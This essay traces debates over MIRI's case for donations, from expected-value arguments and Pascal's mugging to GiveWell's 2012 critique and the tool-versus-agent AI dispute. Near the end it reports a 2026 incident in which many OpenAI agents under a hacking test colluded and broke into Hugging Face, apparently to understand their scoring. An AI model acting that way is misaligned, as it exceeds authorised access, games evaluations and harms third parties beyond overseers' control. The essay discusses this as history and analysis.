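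Goertzel proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and studying how they behave. Humanity could then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. AI companies have in effect adopted the first part of this plan by building models that help their own researchers and publishing reports on what those models do. The plan gives people a chance to learn from mistakes while they are still small. But it needs enough time between generations for somebody to study the results and everyone else to agree on a response, and a self-sustaining acceleration would shorten that time.

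## The argument from small chances and large stakes, 2003–2013

Goertzel and Hanson thought the Institute had made a catastrophe sound too likely. Some of its supporters argued that, even if the two critics were right, so many lives were at stake that a small chance of saving them would justify a donation.

### Counting the people of the future

The largest numbers came from Bostrom (2003), who asked in *Astronomical Waste* what humanity loses by settling the universe later rather than sooner. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. If each person lives for a century, humanity loses tens of trillions of potential lives for every second of delay.

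Yudkowsky had argued for hurrying on similar grounds in 2000, but Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1% of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He argued that for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Writers now usually use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* explains, although the paper's title referred to the loss from delay.

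The argument only works for people who think it is bad if someone who could have lived never does. Many people don't think this, and would say that extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it. The argument also assumes that space settlement is feasible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote in an email conversation published by MIRI (2014) that he had "no clue" how likely that was or how much it would be worth.

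In a follow-up exchange with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the number of people alive, and thought this would lead to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead first replied that disaster shelters would look like an obviously bad idea on that valuation, but then he worked through an example. He assumed a population of 10 billion, a 1% risk of doom, and a $1 billion shelter that removes a thousandth of that risk. The shelter would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, roughly what a good malaria charity needed to save a life. Beckstead doubted that shelters would work so well, but his calculation shows that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't have to rely on astronomical numbers of future people.

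A vast future also makes ordinary charity more valuable. Carl Shulman, who had co-written the Institute's 2010 summary of its case, pointed out that vaccinating children might slightly improve humanity's long-term chances. He guessed that vaccination could be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at existential risk, but probably not 10²⁰ times less. So a donor who counts future people when evaluating one charity has to count them for the other too.

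### Eight lives for a dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, gave the first and last talks at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. In the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone. In the last, she tried to put a value on preventing it.

The New Atlantis (2009), in a largely unsympathetic report on the Summit, recorded two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives, which multiply to 490 million expected deaths. She then divided the benefit of working on the problem among the people and money it would take. A LessWrong reader later transcribed her result in a discussion of a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She gave the same figure for half a day of someone's time.

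That is eight lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. To save eight of the 490 million, a dollar has to remove about one part in 61 million of the risk. If every dollar did as much, $61 million, less than James Martin gave Oxford, would eliminate the risk. Salamon could fairly have answered that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem do more than later ones. But nobody had measured how much a dollar of research reduces the risk, and the estimate depends on that as much as on the 7%.

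She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes seemed high, but she also said that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought the figure might be ten times lower if AI improved slowly rather than suddenly, which is a narrow range for a number whose main input is a guess. The talk was mainly about the value of writing down rough estimates, and Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* praised it as a very nice presentation of how to decide what is worth thinking about.

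A similar estimate on LessWrong shows how easily such a sum can go wrong. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes a 10% risk from AI, and supposes that 100 good papers at $100,000 each would persuade the 30% of researchers who ignore safety but could be won over:

**0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 in a billion per dollar**

With 7 billion people alive, this comes to 21 lives per dollar. The post gives a little over two, which is too low by a factor of about ten. Its author was suspicious of the result because it was so large, but a tenfold error is hard to notice when either figure would be astonishing.

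The 2011 appeal offered to match gifts up to $125,000. At eight lives per dollar, $125,000 from donors would have saved a million people even without the match. One reader, Peter Wildeford, wrote that he would give his money to the Institute if the figure was true. Another thought that any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong, while a third said the figure agreed with their own estimates.

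### Kruel and the afterlife of a number

Critics soon treated Salamon's figure as the Institute's own estimate of its value. *All heil the Robot Jesus* (2012), a hostile blog post, mocked "these folks" for estimating that they saved up to eight lives per dollar. In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had spent years arguing with LessWrong's members, posted a page of numbers about MIRI, in which he attributed to Salamon the claim that each dollar donated to MIRI saved eight lives.

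Those weren't her words, and she had been estimating the value of funding work on the problem in general. Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's director, complained that Kruel had left out her warnings, and other defenders called Kruel an unreliable narrator. But Kruel's reading was a natural one, because The New Atlantis had reported that she ended by urging people to fund the Singularity Institute. The figure was also hardly a casual remark, since it was on the slide behind her as she spoke.

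Muehlhauser nevertheless disagreed with Salamon's claim that the estimate was robust, and Salamon agreed with him. She said the issue now seemed more complicated than it had in 2009, and that her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower, though still high. She handled the criticism well, but her response came four years after the talk. In the meantime, at least one reader had said he would donate if the number was right.

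Kruel's more general complaint was that the Institute's supporters stacked one conjecture on another without testing any of them, then acted on the conclusion. He had interviewed AI experts about the danger, and said that MIRI and LessWrong had not made a similar effort to restate their critics' arguments or have experts review their own. He admitted that he had often mocked them when serious criticism would have been better.

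His supporters were harsher about the method. One said Salamon had invented some numbers and multiplied them to get a self-serving result. But charities with far better data have also been badly wrong. In 2009 GiveWell thought it reasonable to expect VillageReach, a health charity, to save lives for under $1,000 each, an estimate that people later cited as an example of overconfidence. Rough estimates are often the only ones available, and refusing to make any doesn't tell a donor where to give, but it is a mistake to trust them as much as measurements.

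### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself had described how expected-value reasoning can go wrong. In a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, he imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he is given five dollars. Yudkowsky called this "Pascal's mugging", after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had argued that a chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Bostrom wrote a version for the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009, in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

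Suppose you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the stranger is telling the truth. If he threatens 10³⁰ people, paying him five dollars saves 10 billion lives in expectation. No real charity saves that many lives per dollar, so someone who maximises expected value has to pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a larger number. If you set it to zero, no evidence could change your mind, even if he performed miracles in front of you.

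Shulman explained why one respected way of choosing starting probabilities doesn't make bigger threats proportionally less believable, though it might seem that they should be. The method favours hypotheses with short descriptions, halving the probability for each extra binary digit a description needs, but large numbers can have short names. Changing "a million lives" to "a trillion lives" adds one letter, which takes about five binary digits and so divides the probability by about 30, but it multiplies the stakes by a million.

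Critics still use the term against people who fund AI safety, often just to mean that a probability is small. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he had discussed many ideas for directly reducing existential risk and wasn't convinced any of them would help enough to avoid the charge.

Beckstead answered with the example of voting. In some American swing states, a single vote has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody says voters are being mugged. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and that this was enough to escape the charge. With 7 billion people alive, that reduction would save seven lives in expectation, whereas Salamon had claimed eight for a single dollar. If Beckstead's figure is right, a lifetime of gifts to a good malaria charity would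 probably save more people alive today, so the case for preventing extinction depends on the people who would live later.

Karnofsky explained that he called a case a mugging only when he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low, and an enormous payoff still seemed to oblige him to act. If he trusted the numbers, he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths.

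Beckstead then argued that people can often name a minimum probability without knowing the exact one. He couldn't say how likely copper prices were to do really well in 30 years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in 1,000. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably set any minimum for the Institute's chance of success. This seems too strong, since he could imagine evidence that would change his mind. He had made a better point earlier in the exchange. Most arguments for focusing on existential risk, he said, sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. Such an argument doesn't help a donor choose between organisations.

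### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky gave his mathematical answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). He criticised people for acting directly on rough estimates when they should have treated them as evidence and combined them with what they already had reason to believe. He didn't object to maximising expected value in principle.

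Suppose a bathroom scale that is typically wrong by 100 kg shows your friend's weight as 300 kg. You would conclude that the scale was wrong again, because you know roughly what people weigh. You would conclude this even if you thought the scale was no more likely to read too high than too low.

The same reasoning works for charities. Before looking at a particular charity, a donor has a prior, meaning a range of values that charities of its kind might have. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance s². An estimate then gives the charity's value as e, with an error variance of t². The best guess after seeing the estimate is

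**adjusted value = (m × t² + e × s²) / (s² + t²)**

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with less weight on the less reliable figure. Suppose a typical charity has a value of 1, and the prior's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is also 1. Someone then estimates that a new charity is 1,000 times as good.

| Estimate | Standard error of the estimate | Adjusted value |
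|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |

In the first row, the donor should treat the charity as almost exactly average. A cautious donor who divided the estimate by ten would still value it at 100, which is about 100 times too high. This is why Karnofsky thought even adjustments that seem very conservative are usually too small.

The formula also protects a donor from the mugger, at least with this prior. If the standard error always equals the estimate, then past a certain point a bigger promise makes the donor less willing to pay. An estimate of 2 gives an adjusted value of 1.2, an estimate of 10 gives 1.09 and an estimate of 1,000 gives 1.001.

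*Why we can't take expected value estimates* quotes Karnofsky's practical conclusion that GiveWell preferred strong evidence that a gift would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. A philosophy blog post, *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), welcomed the argument for explaining why a guess about a frightening future technology shouldn't count for as much as a well-established probability of an asteroid impact. GiveWell applied the same standard to its own field and, according to its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, later found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of estimates for foreign aid.

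### The trouble with the prior

Shulman agreed that donors should combine estimates with a prior, but he thought Karnofsky's example priors were badly wrong. On a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a charity ten times as good as average is nine standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about one in 10¹⁹, so in practice no such charity could exist. Yet some projects have done far more good than average. A vaccination campaign, for example, wiped out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

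Louie Helm, one of the Institute's supporters, turned this into a joke against GiveWell and credited it to Shulman. If GiveWell had existed 100 years ago, Helm wrote, it would have argued against funding the eradication of smallpox. Shulman replied that he had said the example priors would more or less have ruled out history's great successes, not that GiveWell would have turned one down. He thought Karnofsky himself would find that implication of the priors unacceptable.

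Shulman wanted a prior with a fatter tail, meaning one in which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible. A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1. A rough estimate says that a certain project is worth 1,000, and such estimates appear for half of the outstanding projects but also for one in 20 of the ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds that the project is outstanding rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Its expected value is

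(0.0099 × 1,000) + (0.9901 × 1) = 10.9.

With the bell curve, a donor needs an estimate accurate to within about 10 to reach that value. With the fat tail, a very unreliable estimate is enough, even though the project is still 99% likely to be ordinary. Karnofsky and Shulman therefore disagree about the shape of a curve that nobody has measured for charities of this kind.

Karnofsky replied that his main point didn't rely on a bell curve and that he hadn't endorsed any particular prior. This is true, but the size of the adjustment depends on the prior, and he needed a large adjustment to dismiss the estimates he was criticising. Helm objected that careful analysis made little sense if the last step was to change the answer to whatever felt right. Karnofsky said he was asking for extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, not ignoring the claims, and that he had told the Institute how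 it could produce such evidence.

Someone also has to choose which past cases to base the prior on. Among ordinary charities, eight lives per dollar looks absurd. A few medical research projects have achieved something comparable, but a great many have achieved nothing. Among groups that have predicted the end of the world, the average benefit may be zero or less. The Institute belonged in all three groups because it was a charity that did research and warned of the end of the world.

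### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton argued in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019). People treat many tiny risks as zero, and nobody could get through a day while worrying about all of them. But applying a threshold to many small contributions requires care. If a million donors each remove a millionth of a danger, each could dismiss their own gift as negligible, although together they would remove the danger completely.

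Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later generalised the difficulty in a paper, "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". For example, someone who is certain to save one life might be offered a series of trades, each of which reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current value and makes the prize 1,000 times larger. Each trade looks very favourable, but after 1,375 of them the chance of saving anybody is less than one in a million.

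Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has an unattractive consequence. Accepting all the trades means giving up a sure thing for almost no chance of success. Refusing one of them means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in the risk of getting nothing. The remaining option is to say that each gamble is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. In "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argued for accepting the tiny chances because he thought the alternatives were worse.

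Nobody has found a satisfying solution to the paradox, so refusing to pay the mugger doesn't show that a donor is bad at mathematics. But the paradox is about how much weight to give a probability once you have estimated it, and donors to the Institute were more likely to make a mistake in the estimate.

### Was the chance tiny?

The Institute's leaders didn't want donors to give because of a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky (2012) reported that supporters often told him the Institute's goal was so important that the Institute would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success". He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar also rejected it. Vassar said Karnofsky was attacking a straw man, and he and Yudkowsky held that the Institute's chance of making a difference wasn't tiny.

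Salamon's estimate fits their position better than its reputation suggests. At eight lives per dollar, $1 million would save 8 million expected lives, or about 0.11% of 7 billion, which is equivalent to reducing the chance of everyone dying by about one in 900. People buy insurance against smaller risks. A $100 gift would have only about one chance in 9 million of making the difference, but small contributions to almost any large project also have a tiny chance of doing so, as Beckstead had said of votes.

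This reply answers the charge of mugging, but it gives the Institute more to prove. Someone who says that a tiny chance is enough can dismiss doubts about the staff and the plan, because the stakes will make up for them. Defending a claim of one chance in 900 for each million dollars requires showing that the staff are capable and that the plan could work, and Karnofsky had already decided that the Institute had shown neither.

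## GiveWell's critique of 2012 and the replies

Karnofsky's opinion mattered to the Institute because he had founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator, with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. For years GiveWell dealt mainly with international aid, where it could check claims against data. GiveWell (2022) reported raising nearly $600 million in 2021 for the organisations it recommends. It was far smaller in 2012, but some of its readers were also interested in the Institute and kept asking for GiveWell's opinion of it.

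### Two conversations in 2011

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He based this view on reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, with a few other people present. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, and Vassar wanted a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects like nutrition. All this cost about $500,000 a year. The Institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000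 of it from Peter Thiel.

Karnofsky asked whether a lot more money would lead to a lot more work. He was told that the Institute had no immediate plans for more funding, though it was thinking about better premises, Vassar's panel needed money, and a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. An evaluator can hardly recommend a charity to new donors on the basis of that answer. Karnofsky wondered instead whether to tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop, which he compared to holding or selling a share.

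Karnofsky also wanted to see impressive achievements. If the staff had rare insight into intelligence, he said, they should be able to use it to make something harmless that they could sell, such as software for speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing anything useful for building AGI might work against their mission. Karnofsky doubted this, but his example of translation proved unlucky, because Google researchers tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on translation when they introduced it in 2017.

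The notes annoyed some of the Institute's supporters. Louie Helm, who became its development director in September 2011, complained that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself because both came from New York, and that calling this an interview with the Institute was a lie. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet and Vassar had suggested Murray, and that he had included corrections from both Vassar and Amy Willey Labenz. Helm admitted he hadn't known any of this. Muehlhauser made a better complaint, that the interview was out of date. But in January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the Institute now implied it could use more money and still had shown no interest in explaining how.

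Murray's group had named Jaan Tallinn as a supporter, and Karnofsky spoke to him by phone on 10 May 2011. In their jointly edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky first asked whether the Institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem, which the AI developers he had talked to didn't necessarily know about. This is high praise for the Institute's advocacy, but it doesn't help a donor judge the quality of its research.

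Karnofsky still disagreed with the Institute afterwards. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes his view that he and Tallinn differed more over philosophy and how people would use AI than over computer science. Until then he had given his own doubts little weight because he knew so little about AI research, but he had less reason to keep quiet if the disagreement wasn't technical.

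### The critique

Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Several people had read the draft, including Muehlhauser, Alexander Kruel, Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Muehlhauser said that the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect in ways that the Institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. Karnofsky promised to consider up to 50,000 words of official reply and received about 14,000, from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

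He set aside some of the usual doubts, such as whether AGI would come soon and whether a hostile one would bother to attack us. On the second, he remarked that people are far smarter than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, yet we haven't managed it and might well prefer to strike a deal. He would have found the Institute's case strong if those were the only problems, but he objected to its plan.

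### A Friendly AI that goes wrong

Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had succeeded in writing down a goal for a superintelligence and an argument that the goal was safe, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if somebody then switched the machine on. By disaster he meant an outcome as bad as if nobody had tried to make the machine friendly.

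Karnofsky borrowed an illustration from Wei Dai, a LessWrong member. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that systems are secure and later find that they aren't, because the proof contains a mistake or because its definition of "secure" doesn't quite match what people needed. Karnofsky added that an AI might have the right goal but a wrong picture of the world, and that the flaw might not show until the AI had already made large changes. He thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them.

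A month later, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could possibly know this. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but that the brain has at most thousands of distinct areas, so the number of things that can go wrong is limited. He said he would be fairly relaxed if he had two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for a wrong guess. He also denied expecting a proof to guarantee safety. In his view, proving that an AI's goals stay the same while it rewrites itself would only give the project a chance, and most of the rest depended on proving the right thing.

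Even a limited number of possible mistakes can make failure likely if there is only one attempt. Suppose a design has 50 parts that all have to be right, and the designers have a 95% chance with each, independently. The chance that the whole design works is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate. To reach 90%, they would need a 99.8% chance with each part. I made up the 50 and the 95%, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure either.

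Muehlhauser took the objection as agreement, since the Institute had always said that Friendly AI was very hard. He argued that a theory that reduced the danger only somewhat was still worth having if nothing else reduced it more, so the question was whether Karnofsky had a safer alternative. Karnofsky disagreed, because even if his own alternative failed, somebody might later find another, and in the meantime the Institute would be promoting an approach he considered highly dangerous.

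As of 2026 nobody has switched on a powerful AI relying on a proof that it was safe, so Karnofsky's 90% estimate remains untested. AI companies train a model, test it, release it and try to correct what goes wrong, which is much closer to what he recommended. This works as long as people can survive the mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the theory first because he expected a mistake that would leave nobody alive to correct it.

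### Tools and agents

Karnofsky called his alternative "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows you the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings and get another. The program isn't designed to make you go anywhere, so deceiving you would serve no purpose.

He described two programs that begin in the same way, by calculating which action would best achieve some goal, given a fixed set of data. They differ only in what comes next:

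- A tool displays the action, with its likely effects and some alternatives.
- An agent carries the action out.

Karnofsky argued that almost all software can run as a tool, so programmers could leave out the instruction to carry out the chosen action. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead have listed its best answers with a score for each. He also argued that a tool would differ from Vinge's prisoner because it would have no wish to escape. He thought a general intelligence that worked as a tool would be extraordinarily useful, and that people could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent. Its help would probably make any earlier theory of Friendliness pointless, in his view.

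It bothered Holden Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute had published almost nothing about the distinction between tool AI and agent AI. To him, the Institute seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent, and so to be laying the groundwork for the more dangerous kind.

Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. Deep Blue can recommend a chess move, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible moves. A planning machine might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen such answers, people would be taking the machine's plans on trust, and it would make little difference whether a person or the machine carried them out.

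Asking for plans that people can understand also causes problems. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a LessWrong commenter's story about a patient who asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, all without human approval, because consulting a person would usually be more trouble than it was worth. He listed people who had thought hard about AI, including Good, Minsky and Vinge, none of whom had come up with tool AI as the obvious solution. This is a fair answer to the charge that the Institute had been negligent, but it doesn't show whether tool AI is a good idea. Yudkowsky's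 main point was that somebody has to work out which designs are safe, including tools, and that the Institute existed to gather people who could.

Karnofsky then tried to be more precise. He started from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, and supposed that someone had found a practical approximation of it:

1. Write a program that calculates the best plan and prints it in readable form, but has no means of carrying it out.
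2. Question the program about the plan's effects, and adjust its goal until the plan looks safe.
3. Carry out the plan by other means.
4. Repeat until the plans are reliably safe, and only then automate more of the process.

Yudkowsky answered that even the first step fails. AIXI predicts what it will observe next by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what any of them represents. One might model the world as atoms and another as something no physicist would recognise, so it is unclear what a readable printout would contain. AIXI's goals also concern only its sensor readings. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the world beyond its sensors, even a simple one in a toy universe.

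Perhaps the best forecast came from a system administrator who commented on the critique. He wrote that when he automated a job, he started with a program that answered his question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser made a similar point about incentives, arguing that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent, because agents are powerful. Karnofsky had already considered such a race. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an AGI for the sake of power would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the world would need security measures against such people more than it needed the theory.

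### Tools that became agents

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, which match neither side's picture closely. Nobody chose a utility function for them, a formula that scores outcomes for the machine to maximise. Companies trained them to predict text, and then to produce answers and complete tasks in ways that earned good ratings. The training pushes a model towards high scores, but no line of the finished program specifies a goal, and the model lacks the separate step for ranking possible actions that Karnofsky's tool would have.

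The first popular chatbots were tools in his sense, because they displayed text and a person decided what to do with it. In a later discussion of the debate, one commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because these systems had far more uses than the tool camp would have predicted and yet showed hardly any agency, which the commenter found surprising.

That changed when companies connected the models to software that carries out the commands they write. Most people value finished work more than advice on how to do it. Karnofsky was right that a tool can differ from an agent only in the last step, but this is less reassuring than he thought, because that step is easy to add. He had also expected that only someone greedy and shortsighted would let an AGI act before being very sure of it. Companies seem to have acted more like the system administrator, who gives a program more freedom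 each time it does well.

In July 2026 some of these agents went far beyond their instructions. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were not meant to be in contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

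Nobody had written these agents a utility function, yet they pursued a goal by unauthorised means. The incident supports the Institute's general warning more strongly than its theory of where the danger would come from. It also counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would by default resemble Google Maps.

The feedback he valued worked, but slowly. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. People could still correct a mistake of this size, but a more capable group of agents might have done much more in a week.

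### A chain of assumptions

Karnofsky also thought that the Institute's scenario needed many things to be true at once. Put together from different parts of his critique, the assumptions are roughly these:

1. AGI arrives as a distinct jump, not through the gradual spread of specialised programs.
2. Those programs don't first change the world so much that today's theories no longer apply.
3. The AGI pursues a goal that its makers have chosen and written down.
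4. Making it intelligent doesn't already make it friendly.
5. Its builders know the theory of Friendliness and use it.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The theory would then probably be useless, even though every step looked likely. This calculation is only an illustration, since Karnofsky gave no figures for the separate steps. He did say it was over 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Giving each step a 63% chance would produce about the same figure, because the chance of all five holding would be about 10%.

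He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He also said that programmers often can't separate intelligence from friendliness. For example, they judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was to people, so a cleverer Siri was by definition a more helpful one.

Muehlhauser replied that the Institute wasn't betting on one design. It wanted a team of experts who would keep track of which research was likely to matter as AI developed. He added that the case didn't depend on a sudden takeoff, only on machines eventually doing most tasks, not necessarily doing what we like, and people being able to start improving the odds now. This reply has some force, because if the team has three independent ways of being useful, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. But the three aren't independent if they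 all rest on the same mistaken idea of what an AGI will be like.

One reader found the reply unsettling and thought it sounded like an attempt to avoid specifics. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission needs a better organisation. Outsiders can check whether a charity has made progress on a narrow mathematical problem, but if it promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI, donors have much less to check and are in effect betting on the staff.

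By 2026 his doubts about the details had held up well. AI has not advanced in a single jump, and nobody set the goals of today's models by writing down a formula. His conclusion has held up less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were very capable but did something their makers didn't want, and he had expected this difference between ability and good behaviour to look unimportant. Training a model to be helpful does seem to improve both together for ordinary requests, as he suggested with Siri, but plainly not for all of them.

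### The charges against the organisation

Karnofsky liked many of the people at the Institute. He thought they sincerely wanted to help the world and cared more about being right than about being polite. But he had not seen evidence that they were suited to the job.

Karnofsky wrote that few impressive people endorsed the Institute's views, and he wasn't sure that its best-known supporters agreed with them. From their talks at the Summit, he gathered that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute lacked endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He added that the leading AI textbook now spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI.

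The Institute had also passed up chances to test itself. It had begun to publish a strategic plan and monthly updates, but the only clear targets Karnofsky could find were tasks such as designing a new website. Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that nobody can quickly check a forecast about events 30 years away. He was right about the forecasts, but that delay was why Karnofsky wanted some other test, one that would give donors evidence sooner.

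Karnofsky's sharpest criticism was that the Institute's staff and supporters thought themselves unusually rational without good evidence. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they showed that their writer was unusually rational, just as sensible essays about what makes a good basketball player don't show that the writer can play. He worried that this belief harmed the Institute, because people who blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning have little reason to improve their own arguments.

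Muehlhauser replied that rationality is only a weak predictor of success. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but said that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Karnofsky thought that among people with a good education and enough money to live on, rationality predicts success strongly. A commenter suggested that the two disagreed because psychologists mostly test for obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate of how many African countries are in the United Nations. Such errors are hardly anyone's biggest problem, so someone can do well on the tests and still run an organisation badly.

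The Institute had been badly run, and the most damaging evidence came from Muehlhauser. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the donor database, expense tracking and bookkeeping he had since introduced were all in the book *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He blamed the earlier lack of many of these practices on "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money.

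Yudkowsky said he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. Donations had kept it going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. Another commenter had seen several small charities, including Wikimedia's British branch, take years to learn the same lessons. So the Institute's failings were probably ordinary, but they are harder to excuse in a group that was about to launch a second organisation to teach people to think better.

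Karnofsky also objected that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness, such as LessWrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. Muehlhauser replied that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough committed people to recruit from, so the Institute had to build a movement first. This answer is plausible, but a charity could give it for decades. One reader asked how donors could know that they weren't just funding more and more movement-building. Karnofsky also complained that he had seen no satisfactory public explanation of the 2009 theft.

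### Advice to withhold money

Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably do more for the Institute's mission by withholding money than by giving it. He didn't want the Institute to lose all its funding, but thought the case for some funding was stronger than the case for its level at the time.

He suggested that people determined to reduce existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds it until they recommend a charity. If the fund had "existential risk" in its name, other groups could see that money was available, and the Institute would have a reason to improve.

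Muehlhauser first objected that donor-advised funds don't have to follow a donor's wishes. After looking into it, he agreed that the large funds Karnofsky had named, run by Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity, were unlikely to overrule a donor. He also argued that reforming the Institute was easier than starting again, because it already had donors, supporters and years of experience running a very unusual kind of charity. He added that reform costs money and doesn't excite donors. The point about money is in tension with his admission that a lack of money hadn't been the barrier to many of the basic reforms.

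Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would be impressive enough, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if a large share of the Institute's donors put their money into funds instead. This is a good question, because money in an account doesn't reduce risk. The donors could still give it to the Institute if nothing better came along, so the main drawback of waiting was the delay. How much that mattered depended on how soon AGI would arrive and how much useful work the Institute would have done in the meantime.

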